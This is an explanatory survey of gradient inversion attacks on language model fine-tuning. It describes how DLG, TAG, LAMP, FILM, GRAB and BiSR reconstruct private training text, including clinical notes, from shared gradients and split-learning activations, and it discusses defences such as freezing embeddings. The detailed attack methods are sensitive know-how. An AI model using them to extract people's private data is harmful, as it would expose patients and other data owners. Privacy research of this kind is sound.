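# Gradient inversion attacks on language model fine-tuning: how private training text is recovered from gradients, and the BiSR attack

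## What an observer of fine-tuning can see

A gradient inversion attack reconstructs private training data from the gradients computed on that data. A gradient is the set of derivatives a training program uses to adjust a model's weights. Organisations that can't easily hand their documents to a third party, such as hospitals and law firms, can train a model together by exchanging gradients instead of records. The privacy of this arrangement depends on how much of the text can be recovered from the gradients. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced the attack, which guesses some data, computes its gradient, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the one a participant shared. Later attacks have recovered film reviews, emails and parts of clinical notes from language models during fine-tuning. One of them, BiSR (2024), works on models whose layers are split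 between a customer's machine and a cloud server. The two sides exchange different numbers from those exchanged in joint training, so the attacker has different information to work with.

### Tokens, labels and gradients

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each token by an embedding, a vector stored as one row of the embedding matrix. The length of that vector is the hidden dimension, d, which is 768 in GPT-2 base and 4,096 in LLaMA-2 7B. A stack of layers called transformer blocks then transforms the vectors. Each block outputs one vector per position in the text, but its attention operation mixes information between positions.

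Decoder models, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA, restrict that mixing so that the vector at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it. An attacker can therefore rebuild the text from left to right, testing one more token at a time. In encoder models, such as BERT, every vector depends on the whole text. Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026) point out in *FedSpy-LLM* that encoders give an attacker no natural order to search in. A wrong guess at one position also changes the vectors at all the others.

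Training a decoder needs no human labelling because the labels come from the text itself. If each word in "the patient takes warfarin daily" is one token, the input is "the patient takes warfarin" and the labels are "patient takes warfarin daily". At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true next token. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced BiSR, describes the label as the input shifted left by one. Anyone who learns the labels therefore has all of the text except its first token.

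The gradient of the loss with respect to some quantity is a list of derivatives, one for each entry in that quantity. Each derivative is how fast the loss would rise if that entry grew slightly. A training step moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Programs usually process a batch of several texts at once and average their gradients. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model already trained on a large general corpus, using a smaller, specialised set of texts.

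Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the number of parameters trained during fine-tuning. It keeps a weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction AB, where A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and d columns, and r is small. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the two adapter matrices hold 65,536 numbers in total, compared with about 16.8 million in W. Participants who fine-tune this way exchange gradients only for A and B, so an observer sees far fewer gradient values.

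### Federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. Their motivating case was everything people type on a mobile keyboard, including passwords and messages. Each participant, called a client, holds its own text and a full copy of the model. A central server also holds the model, but no text.

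In FedSGD, the simplest version of federated learning, the server sends the current weights w to a set of clients. Client k, which has n_k of the n training examples, computes the average gradient g_k on its own data and sends it back. The server then replaces w with w − η Σ (n_k/n) g_k, where η is the learning rate, and starts the next round. Unless the clients add protection such as secure aggregation, which hides individual contributions in a total, the server receives a separate gradient from each client for every trainable weight. It also has the weight values each client used to compute its gradient, because it sent them.

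FedAvg reduces communication by having each client take several training steps before it reports to the server. McMahan and colleagues found that this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. The server receives each client's new weights and subtracts the old ones to get the total change. After a single step, this change is the gradient times −η. After many steps, it is a scaled sum of gradients, each computed at slightly different weights, so it is a less direct record of the data. *Hear No Evil* (2025) notes that early attacks mostly assumed FedSGD. Some recent attacks still do, including *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026), which considers a single FedSGD round. This case is easier for the attacker, which matters when interpreting recovery rates.

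### Split learning

Federated learning asks every client to run the whole model. With billions of parameters many cannot, and a company that sells access to a model may not want to give its weights away. Split learning deals with both problems by cutting the model into consecutive pieces. In the set-up that Qin and colleagues use for LLaMA2-chat-7B, the client holds the embedding layer and the first two of 32 blocks (the Bottom), along with the last two blocks and the output layer (the Top). The server holds the 28 blocks between them (the Trunk). One training step then runs as follows:

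1. The client runs its text through the Bottom and sends the resulting activations, known as smashed data, to the server.
2. The server runs them through the Trunk and returns the result.
3. The client runs that result through the Top and computes the loss against its own labels.
4. The client works backwards through the Top and sends the server the gradient of the loss with respect to the Trunk's output.
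5. The server works backwards through the Trunk and returns the gradient with respect to the smashed data.
6. The client finishes the backward pass through the Bottom.

The text and labels never leave the client, and the server never receives the gradients of the client's weights. It receives the smashed data during the forward pass and an activation gradient during the backward pass, and it has full access to the Trunk.

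In a two-part version, which is also used, the client keeps only the first piece of the model and sends its labels to the server. This is tolerable when the labels are categories such as "cat" or "dog". For a language model the labels are the text, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, so the client would be sending the server the text it wanted to keep private. Keeping the labels on the client doubles the traffic, because activations and gradients cross the network twice.

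### Who might be looking

The attacker is usually assumed to be an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol exactly but tries to work out the private text from what it legitimately receives. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) calls this the assumption underlying most deployed federated systems. Meerza and colleagues observe that an eavesdropper on the connection would be in much the same position. In split learning, the server knows slightly less because the client's parts of the model change during training. It knows the architecture and the pre-trained weights but not the current ones, which Qin and colleagues call semi-white-box access.

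A malicious server alters the model it sends out so that the gradients it gets back reveal more about the training text. In the Decepticons attack, which Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) re-ran for *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models*, the server disables the attention layers and all but the last entry of each feed-forward block's output, so token information reaches the gradient with little mixing.

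The threat from malicious servers depends on whether clients inspect the weights they receive. *No More Guessing* (2026) assumes that clients trust the server and apply its weights unchecked. *Hear No Evil* proposes a statistical test of the weights before training begins, and concludes that with such a test in place, malicious servers pose no serious threat to practical systems. *TIGER* (2026) is more cautious, saying that such attacks extract more but "may be detectable" if clients can audit the model. An audit can't detect the passive attack, because that attack involves no tampering.

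The attacker can also be another client. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) studied a participant who downloads the shared model each round and looks for traces of the others' data. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) gives the arithmetic for a plain average over c clients. A curious client subtracts the weights after a round from the weights before it, then divides by the learning rate to get the average gradient G. It knows its own gradient, G_own, so it can compute the average gradient of the other clients as (cG − G_own)/(c − 1). This works even if the server behaves properly. However, the client gets only one blend of all the others' texts, while a server could examine each client separately.

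### How a gradient carries its input

Much of a transformer consists of linear layers, which multiply an input by a weight matrix. Write the layer as Y = XW, where X has one row per token. The gradient of the loss L with respect to the weights is

∂L/∂W = Xᵀ · ∂L/∂Y,

that is, the input transposed times the gradient at the output. The input appears in the formula as a factor, and the rest is a matter of how well an attacker can separate it from the other factor.

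With one token the separation is trivial. Suppose the input is x = (1, 0, 2) and the gradient at the output is (0.5, −1). Multiplying each entry of x by each entry of the output gradient gives

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 1 | −2 |

The first column is 0.5 times x and the second is −1 times x. An observer who sees only this table knows x up to a scale factor, even without knowing the loss or the label. If x is the input to the first attention layer, it is a token's embedding, perhaps with positional information added and normalisation applied. As Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) note in *DAGER*, the server knows how the model produces such vectors. It can therefore test each token in the vocabulary to see which one fits.

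Suppose the batch also contains a second token, with input (0, 1, 1) and output gradient (1, 1). Adding its table to the first gives the columns (0.5, 1, 2) and (−1, 1, −1). The first column is half the first input plus the second input, and the second column is the second input minus the first, so neither column is a multiple of either input. Both inputs still lie in the plane that the columns span, and most wrong candidates do not, so the attacker can test a candidate by checking whether it lies in that plane. But the inputs in this example have only three dimensions. If the layer had three or more outputs, a third independent token could make the columns span the whole space, and the test would no longer rule out any candidate.

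This adding up distinguishes weight gradients from activation gradients. A weight gradient has the same shape as its weight matrix. In GPT-2 base, the gradient for a query matrix (one of the matrices attention uses) is a 768 by 768 table whether the client trained on five tokens or five hundred, because the contributions of all tokens in the batch are added into the same cells. Shuffling the rows of X and ∂L/∂Y in the same way would leave the product unchanged, so any evidence about word order has to come from somewhere else, such as positional information in the embeddings.

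An activation gradient has the shape of a layer's output. For a 100-token text in LLaMA-2 7B, it has 100 rows of 4,096 numbers, in token order. Each row also carries information about its label, the true next token. Shrikanth and colleagues derive that, at the end of the model, the gradient at each position equals the average of all the tokens' output vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities, minus the output vector of the true next token. The row therefore points away from that token, unless the model had already given it nearly all the probability. In split learning, this signal passes back through the Top before it leaves the client, which obscures it but keeps the rows separate. Since the label at one position is the input at the next, the server could try to decode the same text from either the backward message or the smashed data, an overlap that BiSR exploits.

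### The rows of the embedding matrix

The most direct leak in federated learning follows from the same formula. Looking up an embedding is equivalent to multiplying the embedding matrix by a row that has a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. When X is made up of such rows, Xᵀ · ∂L/∂Y is zero except in the rows of tokens that occurred in the input. Someone who trains on the warfarin sentence therefore sends a table with perhaps a hundred thousand rows, of which only four are nonzero: those for "the", "patient", "takes" and "warfarin". The row for "daily" is zero because the word served only as a label.

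McMahan and colleagues mentioned a version of this in a footnote to the original federated learning paper. They wrote that for a simple model whose inputs are word counts, the non-zero gradients reveal exactly which words a user entered. They expected dense neural networks to be harder to attack but still vulnerable. Melis and colleagues described the leak for embedding layers. Zhu, Liu and Han called it "shallow" because an unordered list of words does not determine the original sentence. That seems to understate the risk, since a list containing a drug name or a surname may be all an attacker needs.

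This leak is weaker in models with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2, Gemma and Llama-3.2-1B, which use one matrix for both the input embeddings and the last layer. The last layer has one row per vocabulary token, which it uses to score that token as the next word. Every row receives a gradient during training, because the model gives every token some probability and the training step lowers it for the wrong ones. In a tied model, this gradient is added to the input gradient in the same rows, so almost none of them is zero. In an untied model, such as Pythia, the two matrices are separate, so the last layer's gradient does not affect the input rows.

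Shrikanth and colleagues measured the effect of tying. On Pythia-160M, which is untied, they identified 866 of the 921 distinct tokens from a gradient that blended 128 film-review sentences, with no false positives. The missing tokens may well be ones that occurred only at the ends of sentences. On GPT-2, which is tied, they kept the 4,096 rows with the largest gradients and tested those further. This caught 875 of 906 tokens, but roughly four in five of the candidates were wrong. An observer of a tied model can therefore still find most of the tokens, but mixed with many false candidates. Tying is common in the small models that people are most likely to fine-tune on their own devices.

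Freezing the embedding matrix removes this leak, because a frozen weight has no gradient to share. Meerza and colleagues describe freezing as standard practice in federated fine-tuning. But the first attention layer can still leak the embeddings. Its query, key and value matrices are linear layers whose inputs come directly from the embeddings, so their gradients contain those embeddings in mixed form. DAGER and FedSpy-LLM both start from these gradients.

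### Scoring a reconstruction

Most experiments use a ROUGE score, given here on a scale from 0 to 100, to measure how much text the attack recovered. ROUGE-1 counts the single tokens shared by the original and the reconstruction, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring tokens, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The usual score is twice the shared count divided by the total count in the two texts.

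Meerza and colleagues give the example of "The dog bit the man" being recovered as "The man bit the dog". ROUGE-1 is 100, ROUGE-2 is 75 because three of the four word pairs survive, and ROUGE-L is 60. The gap was much wider when they attacked GPT-2 on CoLA, a set of short English sentences. Their method first recovered the tokens without their order, which scored 94.3 on ROUGE-1 and 21.2 on ROUGE-2. Putting the tokens in order raised ROUGE-2 to 91.2 and left ROUGE-1 unchanged. An attack reported with ROUGE-1 alone may therefore have recovered little more than a list of words.

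All three scores also weight every token equally. If an attacker recovers every word of a twenty-word note except the patient's name, ROUGE-1 is 95 even though the only identifying word is missing. Meerza and colleagues therefore add a separate score for names and clinical terms. In one reconstruction of a hospital note about a newborn, they recovered nearly the whole sentence, but "olivero" became "oliver" and "sepsis" became "sep and is".

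ROUGE-L can also understate how much a reconstruction reveals. Faustini and colleagues show the sentence "who has seen my snorkel?" reconstructed as "whokel scene has mynorkel?" The only whole word in common is "has", which gives a ROUGE-L of 22, yet most readers could guess the original. The reconstruction of a sentence about whether someone called Mary had considered a question also scored 22, but it was a jumble of words with Mary's name in it twice. Faustini and colleagues knew of no study that had compared ROUGE-L with human judgements of how much a reconstruction reveals.

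*Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026) uses both strict and partial measures of overlap, and holds that the true leakage lies between them. It leaves measures of similar meaning out of its main results because a paraphrase can score well on them even if none of the patient's actual words leaked. The snorkel example suggests that these bounds are looser than the paper holds, at least for scores that match whole words. The strictest alternative is to count only texts recovered in full, as Shrikanth and colleagues do, but then a reconstruction missing only its last token counts as a failure.

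A real attacker cannot compute any of these numbers because it does not have the original text. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) points out that such an attacker can only compare the gradient of the recovered text with the gradient it observed, and infer from a close match that the words and their order are probably right.

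## Adjusting a guess until its gradient matches: DLG, TAG and LAMP

The earliest attacks on language models start with random numbers in place of the text and gradually adjust them until the gradient they produce nearly matches the one the client sent. Between 2019 and 2024, this method, called gradient matching, progressed from a demonstration on three sentences to recovering most of a short sentence from BERT under fairly realistic conditions. It worked poorly on long texts and decoder models, where attacks that test tokens directly have largely replaced it.

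### Deep leakage

Write w for the model's weights, L for the loss and g for the gradient the client sent. DLG, the attack in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, looks for a dummy input x and a dummy label y that minimise

‖∂L(x, y; w)/∂w − g‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences over all the weights. This reverses ordinary training, because the weights stay fixed and the data move:

1. Draw x and y at random from a normal distribution.
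2. Run the model on them and compute the dummy gradient.
3. Measure its squared distance from g.
4. Differentiate that distance with respect to x and y, and move both a small step in the direction that reduces it.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the distance no longer falls.

The fourth step takes the derivative of something that is already a derivative, so the model must be twice differentiable.

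A guess can match the gradient and still be wrong, because different data can produce the same gradient. Suppose a model with one weight w predicts wx, and its loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is (wx − y)x. With w = 1, the private pair x = 2, y = 1 gives a gradient of 2, but so does the pair x = 1, y = −1. The gradient gives only one equation, which isn't enough to determine both x and y. A language model's gradient gives one equation per weight. BERT base has 110 million weights, while a twenty-token sentence has 20 × 768 = 15,360 unknown embedding entries. For one short text, the gradient probably contains enough information, and the hard part is finding the guess that matches it.

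The 2019 paper tested the attack on text using BERT and masked language modelling, in which the model predicts hidden words. The private data were three sentences from a conference website. The attack had recovered the words "annual conference" from one of them by iteration 20, and nearly the whole sentence by iteration 30. But the model had random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from trained ones, and three sentences are too few to show how often the attack works.

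DLG depends heavily on where the search starts. Gupta, Gao and colleagues (2022) ran it on GPT-2 with single sentences from Wikipedia in *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, and its average ROUGE-1 was 3. When they started it from the true sentence with one word changed, it corrected the word. With several words changed, it produced gibberish.

Batches add another ambiguity because the gradient is an average over the N texts and doesn't depend on their order. There are therefore N! equally good solutions, which makes it hard to choose a direction for each update. DLG addressed this by updating one dummy example at a time, and the attack then worked on batches of up to eight images.

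### Why text is harder than images

Small reconstruction errors matter more in text than in images. DLG adjusts embeddings, which can take any value, and at the end replaces each one with the nearest row of the embedding matrix. A vector that lands slightly closer to the wrong row becomes a different word, whereas a pixel that is slightly too bright goes unnoticed. Part of a photograph can still show a face, but Deng, Wang and colleagues (2021) add in *TAG* that the sensitive part of a text is often a few specific tokens, such as a name or a date, which must be recovered exactly.

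TAG kept DLG's search but changed the distance. Most entries of a pre-trained model's gradient are close to zero, and a few are large. Suppose one entry is off by 1 and a hundred others are each off by 0.01. In DLG's squared distance, the large error contributes 1 and the hundred small ones contribute 0.01 between them, so the search all but ignores them. If the attacker adds up absolute errors instead, the two contributions are equal. TAG combines both measures, summing over the layers i

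‖Δᵢ‖₂ + αᵢ‖Δᵢ‖₁,

where Δᵢ is the gap between the dummy and observed gradients in layer i, the first term is the ordinary Euclidean length and the second adds up absolute values. The weight αᵢ is largest for the first layers, which are closest to the text.

On 100 sentences, TAG scored about 1.5 times as high as DLG on ROUGE-1 and 2.7 times as high on ROUGE-2. The scores were still low, averaging 42.0 on ROUGE-1 and 7.8 on ROUGE-2 for BERT base across three sets of English sentences. On a small BERT variant, ROUGE-1 fell from 30.8 for sentences of up to ten words to 13.4 for those of more than fifty.

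Deng and colleagues also found that a model with a vocabulary of 21,128 tokens leaked more text than one with 30,522, with ROUGE-1 scores of 54.9 and 30.8. However, they took the smaller vocabulary from work on a Chinese BERT, and it would split English words differently, so the two tests differed in more than the number of candidate tokens.

### The right words in the wrong order

In *LAMP*, Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022) re-ran DLG and TAG on BERT base with single sentences from CoLA. DLG scored 59.3 on ROUGE-1 and 7.7 on ROUGE-2, and TAG scored 78.9 and 10.2. TAG recovered most of the words but few of the adjacent word pairs. From a sentence about Mary never having kissed a man taller than John, it produced "man seem taller than mary kissed has john mph never".

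The cause is how BERT represents position. Before the first layer, it adds a position vector to each token's embedding, and it has no other information about word order. Suppose the text has token a in position 1 and token b in position 2, giving inputs a + p₁ and b + p₂. An attacker who swaps the tokens feeds in b + p₁ and a + p₂. Since a weight gradient doesn't depend on the order of the input rows, the only error is that each token has the other's position vector, a difference of p₁ − p₂. Guessing the wrong word c instead of a gives an error of a − c. Token embeddings dominate these sums, as *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* points out, so a wrong word worsens the gradient match far more than the wrong order does.

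Small steps also can't swap two words that are in the wrong order. The search would have to move each word's vector across the embedding space to the other's starting point. The mixtures in between match the gradient worse than the wrong order does, so the search gets stuck in a local minimum.

If the position vectors are trainable and the batch holds a single text, the vectors' gradients can make the full sequence easy to recover. A client can prevent this by freezing the vectors.

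### One cycle of LAMP

LAMP deals with the order problem by alternating between small numerical steps and rearrangements. Before the first cycle, it draws 500 random sets of embeddings and keeps the one whose gradient matches best, then tries 500 orderings of that set and again keeps the best.

The continuous phase takes 75 gradient-matching steps on BERT base. It measures the match with either TAG's distance or a cosine distance, which compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their sizes. Balunović and colleagues noticed that the dummy embeddings tended to keep growing longer, probably because attention relies on dot products and the search mainly optimized their direction. They added a penalty equal to the squared difference between the average length of the dummy embeddings and that of the vocabulary embeddings.

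The discrete phase tries 200 rearrangements. Each one swaps two tokens, moves one token, moves a run of tokens, or moves the beginning of the sentence to the end. LAMP snaps the rearranged embeddings to real tokens and uses GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of the result. It then adds the gradient-matching error to a multiple of the perplexity, and keeps the rearrangement if the total falls. Suppose the continuous phase produces "nice weather is." Moving "nice" to the end barely changes the gradient error, but GPT-2 gives "weather is nice." a much lower perplexity, so LAMP accepts the move. The next continuous phase starts from the new order. After 2,000 continuous steps in all, LAMP snaps the embeddings to tokens for the last time.

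On CoLA this raised ROUGE-2 from TAG's 10.2 to 51.9, and ROUGE-1 to 89.6. It recovered the sentence about Mary and John perfectly.

In tests that changed one component of LAMP at a time, choosing rearrangements by gradient match alone, without GPT-2's score, lowered ROUGE-2 to 26.6, slightly worse than the 29.6 it scored with no rearranging. Leaving all the rearranging until the end gave 28.6. Most of the improvement in word order therefore came from using GPT-2's score early enough for the numerical search to build on the rearranged text. Such an attack should do less well on text to which GPT-2 assigns low probability, such as clinical shorthand, but LAMP's test sentences came from linguistics books and film reviews.

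LAMP's results also challenge Deng and colleagues' finding that larger models leak more. When Balunović and colleagues re-ran TAG, its ROUGE-1 did rise with model size, from 43.9 on a six-layer BERT to 78.9 on BERT base and 82.9 on BERT large. But LAMP scored 93.9, 89.6 and 92.0 on the same three models, so a small model gives little protection against a better attack. The BERT large figures are hard to compare with the rest because TAG was given 10,000 steps on that model and 2,500 on the others.

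The choice of distance matters more once training is under way. After two epochs of fine-tuning, the score of the LAMP variant with TAG's distance dropped from 87.5 to 40.3, while the cosine variant still scored 85.8. Balunović and colleagues had expected cosine distance to work well for small gradients because it doesn't depend on their size. They also attacked a FedAvg client that took four small training steps, each on one sentence, before sending its update. ROUGE-1 was 66.5, about the same as for a single step on a batch of four. This suggests that at the low learning rates usual in fine-tuning, FedAvg hides little more than a larger batch would.

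### FILM: collect the words, then write the sentence

Gupta and colleagues gave up matching altogether. Their attack, FILM, targets GPT-2 during next-token training and works in three stages:

1. It reads off the set of tokens in the batch from the nonzero rows of the embedding gradient.
2. It builds a sentence from those tokens by beam search, which extends several partial sentences at once and keeps only the most promising. The model under attack supplies the probabilities, and a penalty discourages repeated word pairs.
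3. It shuffles phrases and single tokens, and keeps changes that lower a score made up of the sentence's perplexity and the size of the gradient it produces.

FILM uses the client's gradient only in its first stage. Its final score uses the size of the candidate sentence's own gradient, which tends to be small for sentences the model has trained on, and does not compare that gradient with the client's. FILM therefore infers word order only from what the model has learned, including what it has memorised of the client's data, so it improves as training goes on. On single Wikipedia sentences, its ROUGE-L rose from 41 before fine-tuning to 53 afterwards.

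Gupta and colleagues reported results for batches of up to 128 sentences, compared with up to four for LAMP. Average ROUGE-1 on Wikipedia text was 74 for a single sentence, 38 for a batch of 16 and 37 for a batch of 128. These numbers are not comparable with LAMP's, because FILM aims to recover one sentence from the batch and LAMP aims to recover them all. With 100 repeated searches on batches of 16, FILM recovered about a third of the sentences with a ROUGE-L above 25, but only 7 per cent of the sentences it generated scored that high, and the attacker would have to work out which ones. Gupta and colleagues had also discarded sentences with a GPT-2 perplexity of 50 or more, which favours an attack that relies on GPT-2's predictions.

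FILM's errors are fluent, which makes them harder to spot than TAG's jumbled words. One private sentence described a man killed in a plane crash in March 1959 on the way to Bangui. FILM's reconstruction kept the crash but changed the date to April 2015 and the destination to "Guadalcanal, Puerto Rico".

The first stage is also less reliable than it looks. Gupta and colleagues report that it identified exactly which tokens were in GPT-2 batches. But GPT-2 uses the same embedding matrix for input and output, so almost every row of the combined gradient should be nonzero. A perfect result seems to require separate access to the input part of the gradient.

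Gupta and colleagues themselves showed that freezing the embedding matrix defeats FILM. When they fine-tuned a pre-trained GPT-2 with the matrix frozen, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 11.40 to 11.48.

### GRAB: frozen embeddings and dropout

DLG, TAG and LAMP all ran with trainable embeddings and without dropout, a common training technique that disables a random selection of a network's activations at each step. GRAB, the attack in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, runs with the embedding layer frozen and dropout on. The attacker then doesn't know which activations were disabled when the client computed its gradient. GRAB therefore represents the dropout pattern as a set of numbers between 0 and 1, which it adjusts together with its guess at the input embeddings.

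Like LAMP, GRAB alternates between numerical steps and reordering, but it replaces LAMP's random moves with a beam search. The search goes through the sentence position by position, tries each recovered token there, and keeps the four versions whose gradients match best. The candidates include the padding token, which fills out the shorter texts in a batch, so the search can also determine where a text ends.

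On BERT base with single CoLA sentences, frozen embeddings and dropout, LAMP scored 75.9 on ROUGE-1 and 36.4 on ROUGE-2. GRAB scored 76.9 and 49.5 without estimating the dropout pattern, and 87.7 and 64.3 when estimating it. GRAB chooses a word order without help from an outside language model. Evidently, the gradient holds usable information about word order, and LAMP's 200 random moves were a poor way to find it.

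The same experiments suggest that much of the apparent effect of model size comes from the optimiser's settings. On BERT large, LAMP scored 17.3 with its default settings and 76.4 with settings tuned for that model. GRAB scored 84.8 with a tuned setup.

GRAB's ROUGE-1 score fell to 54.9 for a batch of 32 and 39.7 for a batch of 128, and these scores probably overstate somewhat how much text it recovered. The evaluation compares each private sentence with every recovered one and takes the highest score, so that the order of the recovered sentences doesn't matter. But one recovered sentence can then count several times, and with 128 to choose from, some overlap is likely by chance. The tests covered only encoders trained to classify sentences.

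### Decoders, batches and long texts

*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* calls decoder models easier to attack, since their own next-token predictions can guide the search. For gradient matching the reverse seems to be true. *DAGER* re-ran TAG and LAMP on CoLA, using BERT base and GPT-2 base, both trained as sentence classifiers. The ROUGE-1 scores were:

| Attack and model | Batch of 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
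|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAG on BERT | 78.9 | 68.9 | 56.3 | 45.9 |
| LAMP on BERT | 89.6 | 77.8 | 66.2 | 52.9 |
| TAG on GPT-2 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| LAMP on GPT-2 | 73.3 | 26.8 | 13.4 | 8.9 |

On GPT-2, LAMP's score fell by nearly two thirds when the batch grew from one sentence to two. Some of this drop may be due to tuning, because the re-run used the settings from the original papers, neither of which had attacked a GPT-type model. GRAB's results on BERT large show how much tuning can matter. However, the score also falls with batch size on BERT, where the settings were right.

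Recovery declines similarly as texts get longer. On BERT base, LAMP's ROUGE-2 for a single text fell from 51.9 on CoLA, where sentences typically have five to nine words, to 16.3 on film-review sentences of 14 to 27 words. On GPT-2, its ROUGE-1 was 10.1 for a 512-token extract from a court judgment.

Computing time also limits the method. Each of its thousands of steps computes the gradient of the whole model and then a derivative of that gradient. LAMP took about 50 hours to attack 100 batches of eight film-review sentences on GPT-2, while DAGER, which tests tokens instead of adjusting a guess, took 3.5 hours. *TIGER* (2026) describes full gradient matching as "costly and unstable for modern models".

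### When the labels are the text

The attacks also differ in what they take for granted:

| Attack | Labels | Text lengths | Embedding matrix in its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLG, TAG | Guessed along with the input | Known | Trainable |
| LAMP | Known | Known | Trainable |
| FILM | Not needed | Longest one read from position gradients | Must be trainable |
| GRAB | Guessed along with the input | Only the longest known | Frozen |

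For a classifier, it is a mild assumption that the attacker knows the label. With a single example, the attacker can read the label from the last layer's gradient. The derivative of the loss with respect to a class's score is that class's predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is the true one, so it is negative only for the true class. The true class's row of the gradient therefore points in the opposite direction from all the others, and *iDLG* (2020) uses this to fix the label before searching for the input. With two possible labels per sentence, an attacker can try all 16 combinations for a batch of four sentences, but a batch of 32 has over four billion. GRAB's guesses make this enumeration unnecessary and have little effect on its score. On single sentences it scored 88.6 without the labels and 87.7 with them, a difference well within the random variation between runs.

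In next-token training, the labels are the text's own tokens, so assuming they are known, as LAMP does, would reveal everything but the first token. The attacker therefore has to guess the labels as well. For a twenty-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000, an unconstrained guess at the labels has a million entries, compared with 15,360 for the input embeddings in GPT-2 base. *Decepticons* (2022) notes that TAG's label guesses become uncertain with so many options, and that the attack weakens as the vocabulary grows.

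However, *DAGER* observes that next-token training puts more information into the gradient, because every position contributes its own error. That may be why TAG averaged a ROUGE-1 of 39 on single Wikipedia sentences when Gupta and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 with this kind of training, compared with 7.0 in DAGER's classification test, though the texts also differed. Recovering the labels would also be enough to reveal the text, and BiSR uses this in split learning by applying gradient matching to the labels.

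## How BiSR reconstructs text from split fine-tuning

BiSR (Bidirectional Semi-white-box Reconstruction) is an attack by the server in split fine-tuning, where the server runs the model's middle layers and the client keeps the first and last layers. The server never receives a gradient for the client's weights, so it can't use the attacks on federated learning without modification. But in each training step the client sends it two messages, the output of the first layers (called smashed data) and a gradient from the last layers. Both contain one row of numbers per token, and BiSR recovers the same text from both. It makes a rough guess with a small decoding network, then adjusts the guess to fit first the gradient and then the smashed data.

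### What the server has to work with

In most of their experiments on LLaMA2-chat-7B, Chen, Qin and colleagues, who introduced BiSR, split the model's 32 blocks between a client and a server. The client held the Bottom (the embedding layer and the first six blocks) and the Top (the last five blocks and the output layer), and the server held the Trunk (the 21 blocks in between). Chen and colleagues consider a single client because adding more changes how the server combines updates but not each client's messages.

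The server keeps a record of what passes through it:

| What the server has | How it gets it | What BiSR uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Smashed data | The client sends it in the forward pass | The first guess, and forward matching |
| Trunk output | The server computes it | Input to a copy of the Top in backward matching |
| Gradient at the Trunk output | The client sends it in the backward pass | The target of backward matching |
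| Pre-trained Bottom and Top | They are public, or the server's owner built them | Stand-ins for the client's layers |
| Auxiliary text | The attacker collects it | Training the decoding network |

The auxiliary text may resemble the client's data, but BiSR doesn't require it to.

The server has white-box access to the Trunk, meaning it knows the exact weights at every step. It has only semi-white-box access to the Bottom and Top, meaning it knows their architecture and pre-trained weights but not their current weights. Chen and colleagues consider this realistic because many pre-trained weights are public, and a company that sells access to its own model already has that model's weights. Older split-learning systems typically trained small models from random starting weights, so the server had no pre-trained weights to use.

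Semi-white-box access is a fairly cautious assumption for some real systems, which give the server more access than that. In split federated learning, as Liu and colleagues describe it, clients periodically upload their own layers for a server to average. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* that the server can then hold the same model as the clients, which makes the labels much easier to infer.

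### Fine-tuning changes little

The attack assumes that fine-tuning does not drastically alter the core characteristics a model acquired in pre-training, so the client's layers still produce activations and gradients much like those of the server's pre-trained copies. Chen and colleagues call this assumption "Not-too-far". It concerns what the layers output, so a client could change their structure without violating it. The Trunk limits how far those outputs can drift, because it learned in pre-training to process activations of a particular form. A Bottom whose activations strayed far from that form would spoil the client's own training.

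Other measurements support the assumption. Most use cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports similarities of 0.9975 to 0.9999 between the weights of several models before and after further training. For two vectors of equal length, a similarity of 0.9975 means they differ by about 7 per cent of that length. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports values above 0.99 for the transformer blocks in all eight configurations it covers, although almost every weight matrix had changed slightly.

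Activations matter more to the attacker than weights. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared its activations on the same held-out texts before and after. After up to 2,000 training examples, the similarity was at least 0.996 at layer 7 of 26 and at least 0.960 at layer 22. The high similarity at layer 7 helps the attacker because the Bottom consists of early layers. The lower figure for layer 22 probably overstates the difficulty at the Top, because it includes changes from all the earlier layers. A split-learning server sees the real Trunk output, so only changes inside the Top can introduce error there.

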